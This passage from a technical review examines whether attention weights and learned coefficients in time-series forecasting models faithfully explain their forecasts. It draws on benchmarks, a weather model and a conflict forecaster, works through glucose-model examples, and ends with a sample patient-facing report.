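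When Hashemi and colleagues removed text-to-figures attention completely from the model in the influenza study and retrained it, its squared error rose by 0.11, from 1.04 to 1.15. Masking three weeks in the trained model raised the error far more, by 1.44. The retraining result comes from a single seed, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference suggests that a trained model can depend heavily on a component that a retrained model could largely do without. Masking is the relevant test for explaining the existing model, while retraining is more relevant to choosing a simpler design.

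### Explanations compared with known equations

In *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) tested four established attention models on synthetic series. They built ten datasets with up to 100 series each, trained every model several times, and compared the models' attention with the rules used to generate the data.

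Some of the models failed on simple data. In one dataset, each of five series depended only on its own past, so the correct explanation for each series gives all the attention to that series. Seq2graph gave every series an attention weight between 0.18 and 0.22, almost the same as the 0.20 of equal attention. In another dataset, two series drove each other. TCDF, a convolutional model, attributed both to a single series, and that series differed between training runs. DA-RNN spread its attention almost evenly over the other series in a dataset where the first series drove all of them.

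The fourth model, IMV-LSTM, did much better. It keeps a separate internal memory for each series, so its attention weight for a series applies only to information from that series. It identified the right sources in both simple datasets and in a physics simulation with 100 series, where each point on a grid responds to its four neighbours.

Attention over time steps was less successful. The series that depended on their own past depended on values three and seven steps back, but the attention weights were higher at the end of the window in IMV-LSTM and at the beginning in seq2graph. Barić and colleagues suspect that the recurrent networks inside these models are the cause. The state of such a network at the last step also contains earlier readings, so high attention on that step doesn't mean that the last reading matters most.

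In the most relevant dataset, two of the four series follow their own past. The other two switch between copying series 1 and series 4, depending on whether series 1 was above 0.5 five steps earlier.

| Series | Source when series 1 was above 0.5 | Source otherwise | Main source according to IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own past | Its own past | Its own past |
| 2 | Series 1, five steps earlier | Series 4, two steps earlier | Its own past |
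| 3 | Series 1, four steps earlier | Series 4, four steps earlier | Its own past |
| 4 | Its own past | Its own past | Its own past |

IMV-LSTM's explanation was right for series 1 and 4 and wrong for series 2 and 3. TCDF made the same mistake.

No fixed coefficient could describe series 2 correctly. The multiplier of series 1 is one on one side of the threshold and zero on the other, so an average of 0.5 would be wrong for every forecast. Series 1 also both determines which series is copied and can supply the copied value, much as a channel does in an attention model. If the relevant reading of series 4 is 3 and the reading of series 1 from five steps earlier rises from 0.4 to 0.6, series 2 falls from 3 to 0.6, ignoring noise. This fall cannot be inferred from the multiplier of series 1, which is zero before the change and one after it.

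The wrong explanations may still be faithful to the models. IMV-LSTM's squared error was 0.258 on the switching data, compared with 0.005 on a dataset in which several series influenced each other by fixed rules. A separate forecaster that uses only the past of the series it predicts had an error of 0.250 on the switching data. IMV-LSTM therefore showed no visible benefit from using the other series and had probably not learned the switch. If it really forecast series 2 mainly from that series' own past, its attention correctly reflected how the model made its forecasts, though not how the series in the data were related.

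Relying on a series' own past is also a reasonable shortcut here. While series 1 stays above the threshold, the previous value of series 2 is a copy of series 1 from one step before the value needed to forecast series 2. These two values are usually close because series 1 averages two of its own past values and adds only occasional noise, so it changes slowly.

Another dataset shows more clearly that a model can forecast accurately while its explanation is wrong. It contains two series that follow the logistic map, a simple nonlinear rule, and a third that averages delayed values of the other two. In the chaotic version, IMV-LSTM's squared error was 0.00009, but its attention for the third series was wrong. In a version where the series settled at a constant value, the error was practically zero and the explanation was completely wrong. When the series are constant, any source predicts equally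 well, so nothing in the data distinguishes the true one.

Barić and colleagues compared attention weights with the equations that generated the data. Their study shows that a model can forecast well and still give an incorrect account of the data. Because they did not change individual inputs and rerun the models, the study cannot show how often the attention weights misdescribed the model itself.

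Barić also developed DCIts, the model that computes a new linear equation for each window, with Horvatić. They tested it on datasets from the same benchmark. The model had to recover coefficients, each with a sign, a size and a time lag, which is harder than finding the right source. On data in which the first series drives all the others, DCIts's estimates were close to the true coefficients, while DA-RNN had barely distinguished the sources in data of the same form.

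That result is encouraging, but it shows only that a flexible model can recover a fixed rule when the true coefficients are constant. A test of the harder case, where the rule changes with the input, would need to check whether the recovered coefficients change at the right moment and whether they predict the effect of an input that causes the change.

Barić and Horvatić trained each candidate architecture five times and chose the default based on both its forecasting performance and how stable its coefficients were across runs. The final model's coefficients are therefore stable partly because of that selection, and runs on other data might not agree as closely.

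### A large coefficient with almost no effect

The closest comparison between a learned coefficient and the effect of rerunning the model comes from weather forecasting. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, built a model called CLARA that forecasts the weather at a station from current observations there and at other stations. It distributes attention among the stations and favours those that lie upwind. To do this, it subtracts a penalty from each station's attention score:

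score = content score − γ × distance from the upwind point

The content score depends on the observations, and the distance is in units of 100 km. The learned coefficient γ depends only on the forecast's lead time, so it is the same for all weather conditions. A user might well take a large γ to mean that the upwind stations strongly influence the forecast.

Yi and Seo tested this reading on synthetic data in which they controlled the influence of the other stations. They raised one variable at the five most influential neighbours, reran the model and measured the change in the forecast. This change was a total effect because the model recalculated everything. They repeated the test 4,400 times for each forecast horizon and training run.

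The true influence of the neighbours varied eightfold between horizons, from 0.1 to 0.8, but γ stayed between 1.54 and 1.72, so it gave almost no indication of where the neighbours mattered most. The reruns were accurate at every horizon. The true effects averaged between 0.05 and 0.26, and the model's responses differed from them by less than 0.008 on average. CLARA had learned the influence correctly but had stored it outside γ.

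The control data were even more revealing. Here the neighbours had no influence at all, and three training runs produced very different coefficients for forecasts 48 hours ahead:

| Training run | γ at 48 hours | Average effect of the neighbours on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | Below 0.004 | Below 0.0001 |
| Second | 24.3 | Below 0.0001 |
| Third | 3.40 | Below 0.0001 |

With a γ of 24.3, a station 100 km further from the upwind point receives almost no attention. Yi and Seo found that this penalty changed the attention weights by an average of 15.8 nats, as much as if all the attention moved to a station that would otherwise receive one seven-millionth of it. Yet the neighbouring stations did not affect the forecasts, probably because the model had learned to discard the information attention collected from them, which was useless for these forecasts. If so, the data did not determine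 γ, and its final value arose by chance during training.

Part of the problem is that the effect of γ depends on how much the content scores differ. A penalty of two points matters a lot if they differ by one point and very little if they differ by 20. Yi and Seo therefore divided the spread of the penalties by the spread of the content scores. In the synthetic data with real influence, this ratio ranked the horizons almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.54 for γ.

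Even the ratio between γ and the content scores is not enough to predict the size of an effect. In models trained on real Korean weather data, Yi and Seo halved or doubled both together, which kept the ratio the same. For forecasts six hours ahead, the penalty improved the model's accuracy score by 0.0012 with both halved, 0.0077 with both unchanged and 0.0233 with both doubled. Larger scores make softmax concentrate attention more sharply, so the penalty can have a much larger effect at the same ratio. Yi and Seo conclude that researchers should measure influence by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

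The coefficient tested in this study, γ, acts inside the attention scores. It therefore corresponds to the basic forecaster's scoring coefficient u_c, which displays usually leave out, rather than to the channel coefficient w_c. A channel coefficient of 24 could not lack effect in the same way, because in the basic model with linear scores, raising that channel by one unit at every time step would always raise the forecast by 24.

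## Model designs and reports that make coefficients reliable

In the basic model with linear scores, the channel coefficient is guaranteed to describe how the forecast changes only when a whole channel shifts, but most users ask about a single reading, such as one dose or one meal. A developer can extend the guarantee to single readings by limiting what the attention weights depend on, or keep flexible weights and report how they affect the forecast.

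### Attention fixed by position

In the strictest design, the model learns one attention score for each position in the window, and the scores do not depend on the readings. Every window then has the same attention weights, so the forecast is a linear function of the readings. Adding δ to the reading of channel c at step t changes the forecast by exactly a_t w_c δ, however large δ is. If the glucose model always used its static profile of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, an extra unit of insulin at the middle step would lower the forecast by 9.1 mg/dL after any meal.

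The guarantee also holds for models with several attention heads, because the sum Σ_k a_(k,t) w_(k,c) is then the same in every window, so a developer can print it once. If the model applies a curve to each channel, as GATSM does, the change in the forecast is a_t w_c times the difference between the curve's values at the old and new inputs. The guarantee fails if the model also rescales each series within the window, as PatchDecomp does.

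Fixing the coefficients makes the model less flexible. Ji and colleagues observe that a model with the same coefficients for all inputs typically reduces to an ordinary linear model. Such a model cannot learn that insulin matters more after a large meal. With one head, it is even more restricted than a linear regression. For 36 time steps and three channels, a regression has 108 free coefficients, but in the one-head model, 36 position scores and three channel coefficients determine all 108. Insulin and carbohydrate must therefore share one time profile, although they act on the body at different speeds. Extra heads relax this restriction, but the model remains linear.

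The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the data, and a developer can estimate it by running the existing model with a static profile. *MICA* (Potosnak, Żukowska and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It adds a layer that mixes information between channels to a forecaster that had treated each channel separately, and compares equal channel weights, learned weights that stay fixed after training, and weights computed from the input. The table gives each version's average rank over 18 forecasting tasks (1 is best) and its mean absolute error on simulated glucose data, in which each channel is one patient.

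| Channel weights | Average rank | Error on simulated glucose |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing between channels | 3.4 | 5.59 |
| Equal | 1.7 | 4.24 |
| Learned and fixed | 2.5 | 4.27 |
| Computed from the input | 2.4 | 4.30 |

Mixing the channels helped, but computing their weights from the input did not improve on equal weights. On the glucose data, the three mixing versions differ by less than the variation between training runs. However, these weights are inside an attention layer whose queries and keys still depend on the input, so even the version with equal weights is far from linear. The comparison gives no evidence about fixing the attention over time steps. The results suggest trying the simple version first, since input-dependent weights are not necessarily more accurate.

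### Attention computed from other variables

A less restrictive design lets the attention weights vary, but only with variables that the user's question leaves unchanged, such as the hour of the day. Statisticians call this a varying-coefficient model. Fan and Zhang, in *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models* (1999), credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with first exploring its full potential. In its usual form, the outcome is

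Y = Σ_j a_j(U) X_j + noise

Each coefficient a_j is a function of a separate variable U, often called the index. Once U is fixed, the model is linear in the inputs X_j.

If an attention forecaster computes its scores only from the clock time, changing x_(s,c) changes the forecast by exactly a_s w_c per unit. This effect still differs between forecasts. If the attention weight on the time step of an insulin dose is 0.6 in the morning and 0.3 in the evening, an extra unit of insulin would lower the glucose forecast by 12 mg/dL in the morning and 6 mg/dL in the evening. A developer could show these effects in a short table or as a curve over the day, and each entry would correctly give how much the forecast would change if a single dose were one unit larger.

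Neural networks can supply the functions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of models that adapt to context, cites recent versions whose coefficients vary over time or between places. In *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes* (2026), a network learns how the constant, the coefficients on past values and the size of the noise change over time. Time is a safe index because changing a reading doesn't change the date. But extrapolating a coefficient that depends on the calendar date into the future is risky. The hour of the day avoids this problem because it repeats.

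The design fails when the index changes with the input. Suppose the glucose model gives a time step a score of 1 if it contains any insulin and 0 otherwise. Going from two units to three doesn't change the attention weights, so the forecast falls by 11.5, which matches the effective coefficient. Removing the dose also changes the score. After the 100 g meal, the effective coefficient implies that removing both units would raise the forecast by 23, but the forecast falls by 25.5. The same problem arises if attention depends on the time since the last dose and the user asks about an additional dose.

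*Adaptive Varying-Coefficient Linear Models* (2000) deliberately allows this overlap. There the index is a weighted sum of variables that the method estimates from the data, and it can include the inputs themselves. If U = Σ_j β_j X_j, the effect of a small increase in X_j is

a_j(U) + β_j Σ_i a_i′(U) X_i

where a_i′ is the slope of the coefficient function a_i. The second term plays the role of the attention path: X_j also affects the outcome by changing every coefficient. The model becomes more flexible, but a_j(U) alone no longer gives the effect of X_j.

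### A penalty on the attention path

A developer who wants attention to respond to the readings can still discourage it from responding too strongly. This is the idea behind the self-explaining neural networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which have the form

f(x) = g(θ_1(x) h_1(x), …, θ_k(x) h_k(x))

Each h_i(x) is something a person can understand, either a raw input or a learned concept, and k should be small. A network computes each coefficient θ_i(x) from the input. The function g combines the products additively and never falls when one of them rises. The coefficients must also be stable: near any input x_0, there must be a number L such that

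‖θ(x) − θ(x_0)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x_0)‖

The double bars denote the size of a list of numbers. The definition sets no upper limit on L, so the glucose model satisfies this condition even in windows where the effect of insulin has the wrong sign.

The training penalty is what gives the method its force. With raw inputs, the loss is

prediction error + λ ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) lists the forecast's slope with respect to each input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the displayed coefficients equal the true slopes, the penalty is zero.

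For the basic forecaster, the true slopes differ from the displayed coefficients, a_s w_c, only by the attention path, so with linear scores the penalty is

√( Σ_s Σ_c [a_s u_c (v_s − v̄)]² )

In the glucose example, this value is 6.2 after the 40 g meal and 24.0 after the 100 g meal, where extra insulin raises the forecast. Training would therefore penalize the 100 g window most, which is the one with the misleading coefficient. The developer should first put the channels on a common scale.

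As λ grows, the easiest way to lower the penalty is to shrink the scoring coefficients u_c towards zero. If the scores also include a term for position, the model then approaches attention fixed by position. Making all the values within a window similar, or concentrating attention on one step, also lowers the penalty. These solutions are less desirable because they prevent only small input changes from affecting the forecast through the attention weights. The penalty measures only slopes, mostly near the training data, so it gives no guarantee about the effect of removing a whole dose.

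Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that the loss in accuracy was small. On images of handwritten digits, their network classified 99.11% correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one they tried. On data about criminal reoffending and breast cancer, stronger penalties made the coefficients more stable and the predictions somewhat less accurate, although the penalty often improved accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting. These are all classification tasks, and a forecasting model that depends on changing its attention with the input could lose more accuracy.

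"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" measured stability by searching near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Its self-explaining networks did much better on this measure than common post-hoc methods. But a display that always showed a coefficient of −20 for insulin would get a perfect stability score because it never changes, so a stability score is useful only alongside a test of whether the coefficients predict the model's responses.

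For linear scores, a hard limit on u_c gives a stronger guarantee than a penalty. If the values within a window never differ by more than R, keeping |u_c| at or below |w_c| / R ensures that changing one reading by any amount never moves the forecast in the direction opposite to the one w_c indicates. With an insulin coefficient of −20 and values that differ by at most 250, the limit is 0.08. The table compares this limit with the other designs, showing changes in the forecast in mg/dL, starting from two units of insulin and with the channel coefficients unchanged.

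| Score of a time step | Effective coefficient | Third unit, 40 g meal | Third unit, 100 g meal | Both units removed, 100 g meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per unit of insulin (original) | −11.5 | −9.2 | +4.6 | −25.5 |
| Fixed by position | −9.1 | −9.1 | −9.1 | +18.2 |
| 1 with any insulin, 0 without | −11.5 | −11.5 | −11.5 | −25.5 |
| 0.08 per unit of insulin | −7.4 | −7.0 | −4.8 | +7.5 |

The limited version gives the correct sign in every case, but some sizes are still wrong. Its effective coefficient implies a rise of 14.8 when the dose is removed, about twice the actual rise of 7.5. The sizes are all correct only when attention is fixed by position.

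### Later penalties for time series

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to forecasting several series at once. For each time lag k, a network turns the readings at that lag into a matrix of coefficients Ψ_k, which then multiplies the same readings:

x_t = Σ_k Ψ_k(x_(t−k)) x_(t−k) + noise

The method replaces the penalty on slopes with one on the squared change in the coefficients between consecutive time steps. If that change is held at zero, the model behaves like a linear vector autoregression on the training data. On simulated series with known rules, the method was about as good as its competitors at finding which series influence which, and better at finding whether the influence was positive or negative.

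Requiring coefficients to change smoothly over time is weaker than requiring them to match the forecast's slopes. If a series changes slowly, its coefficients can be smooth and still be unreliable for what-if questions. Suppose a single series with reading x has the coefficient 1 − 0.1x, so the forecast is (1 − 0.1x)x. At a reading of 8, the coefficient is +0.2 and the forecast is 1.6. If the next reading is 8.1, the coefficient falls only to 0.19, so the smoothing penalty is tiny. But raising the reading from 8 to 9 lowers the forecast to 0.9, although the positive coefficient implies a rise.

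A penalty on slopes can also miss the attention path if the developer applies it at the wrong layer. *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses up to ten hours of measurements to predict complications after surgery. The model summarises short stretches of the data with attention, then passes the summaries to a recurrent network. A second network learns coefficients that approximate the recurrent network near each input. Multiplying these coefficients by the attention weights gives an effective coefficient for every raw measurement.

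One part of the penalty pulls the coefficients towards the slopes of the prediction, and the other penalizes changes in the coefficients. Both parts apply to the summaries that leave the attention layer, not to the raw measurements that enter it. In the basic forecaster, the summary of channel c is its attention-weighted average, z_c, and the forecast is b + Σ_c w_c z_c. Each coefficient w_c is constant and equals the slope of the forecast with respect to z_c. Both parts of the penalty would therefore be zero for the glucose model, even in the window where extra insulin raises the forecast.

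The surgical model's explanations still did well in the researchers' comparison. Their instability score was 3.5, compared with 5.3 to 12.4 for six other methods, and removing the measurements they ranked highest affected the prediction more. However, the sum of the contributions differed from the predicted probability by a root-mean-square error of about 0.48. That is large on a scale from zero to one, although it was the smallest error among the methods compared on this measure.

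### Reporting responses as well as coefficients

When a redesign would reduce accuracy too much, the developer can keep the model and improve the report. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to a year ahead, shows the value of this approach and some of its pitfalls. It trains a separate model for each country or small area. Each of the 123 country-level predictors has a gate, a learned number that multiplies the predictor before it enters the attention layers. The trained model uses the same gates for every forecast horizon.

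A gate alone is a poor explanation of a forecast, even though it resembles a channel coefficient. Like the selection weights of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, gates are never negative, so they cannot show whether a predictor raises or lowers the forecast. Their size is also partly arbitrary, because the matrix that multiplies the gated predictors can cancel any rescaling of a gate.

Iacus and colleagues therefore add two measures that rerun the whole model. Ablation sets a predictor's gate to zero and records the relative increase in squared error. Elasticity multiplies the predictor's values throughout the window by 1.1 and records the percentage change in the forecast. Elasticity measures a total effect because the model recalculates its attention for the changed input.

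The gates often did not match the elasticities. In many of the countries with the most intense conflict, past deaths had large gates at several time lags, but the forecast was usually sensitive to only a few of those lags. The gates alone would not have revealed that the forecast responded most to life expectancy in Ukraine and to the efficiency of industrial water use in Mexico and Rwanda.

The elasticities are also easy to misread, because the 10% increase applies to standardised values. If a predictor has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a reading of 120 is standardised to 1, and raising that to 1.1 is equivalent to a reading of 122. A reading of 80 is standardised to −1, and multiplying by 1.1 lowers it to the equivalent of 78. The test moves readings away from their mean, so a positive elasticity does not show that a higher reading raises the forecast. It also moves predictors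 more when they have drifted far from their historical mean, which may explain why slow-moving statistics such as life expectancy are prominent.

The country-level charts divide each score by the largest score for that country, so a value of 0.4 means 40% of the largest score. However, the paper describes values above 0.4 for Rwanda as a 40% increase in error. Reports are easier to understand if they keep scores in their original units.

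A report on an attention forecaster as a whole should give the range of each channel's effective coefficient over many windows and the share of windows in which the coefficient is negative. With several heads, these figures show whether the coefficient's sign is dependable. With one head, that sign never varies, so the report should also give the range and sign of the total effect.

Ten windows from the glucose model show why. They all have the original glucose readings and two units of insulin, but the meals range from 5 to 95 g in steps of 10 g.

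| Measure for insulin | Range over the ten windows | Windows with a negative sign |
|---|---|---|
| Effective coefficient | −11.5 in all | 10 |
| Contribution of the two units | −23 in all | 10 |
| Effect of a third unit | −17.3 to +3.5 | 8 |

In the reruns, the direction reverses for meals above about 80 g, so the developer can use that threshold to decide when to warn the user.

### A sample report for one forecast

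The following report is for the window with two units of insulin and a 100 g meal, assuming the model forecasts 30 minutes ahead. It leaves out the coefficient of −20 and the attention weights because a patient can't use either to answer a practical question. A real report would also give the model's typical error.

> Your forecast for 30 minutes from now is 252 mg/dL. Your recent glucose readings make up 150 of this, carbohydrate adds 115, insulin takes away 23, and the remaining 10 is a fixed amount in every forecast. The forecast would be 257 with three units of insulin instead of two, 227 with no insulin, 229 with 80 g of carbohydrate instead of 100 g, and 242 if every glucose reading were 10 mg/dL lower. This forecast is not safe to use for choosing an insulin dose. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but a fault in the model makes the forecast go up here when you enter more of it. We tested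 an extra unit in ten cases with the same glucose readings and dose as yours but different meals. The forecast went down, as it should, in eight cases and up in the two with the largest meals. You can't tell from these numbers how your body would respond to a different meal or dose, because they only describe how the forecast depends on what you enter.
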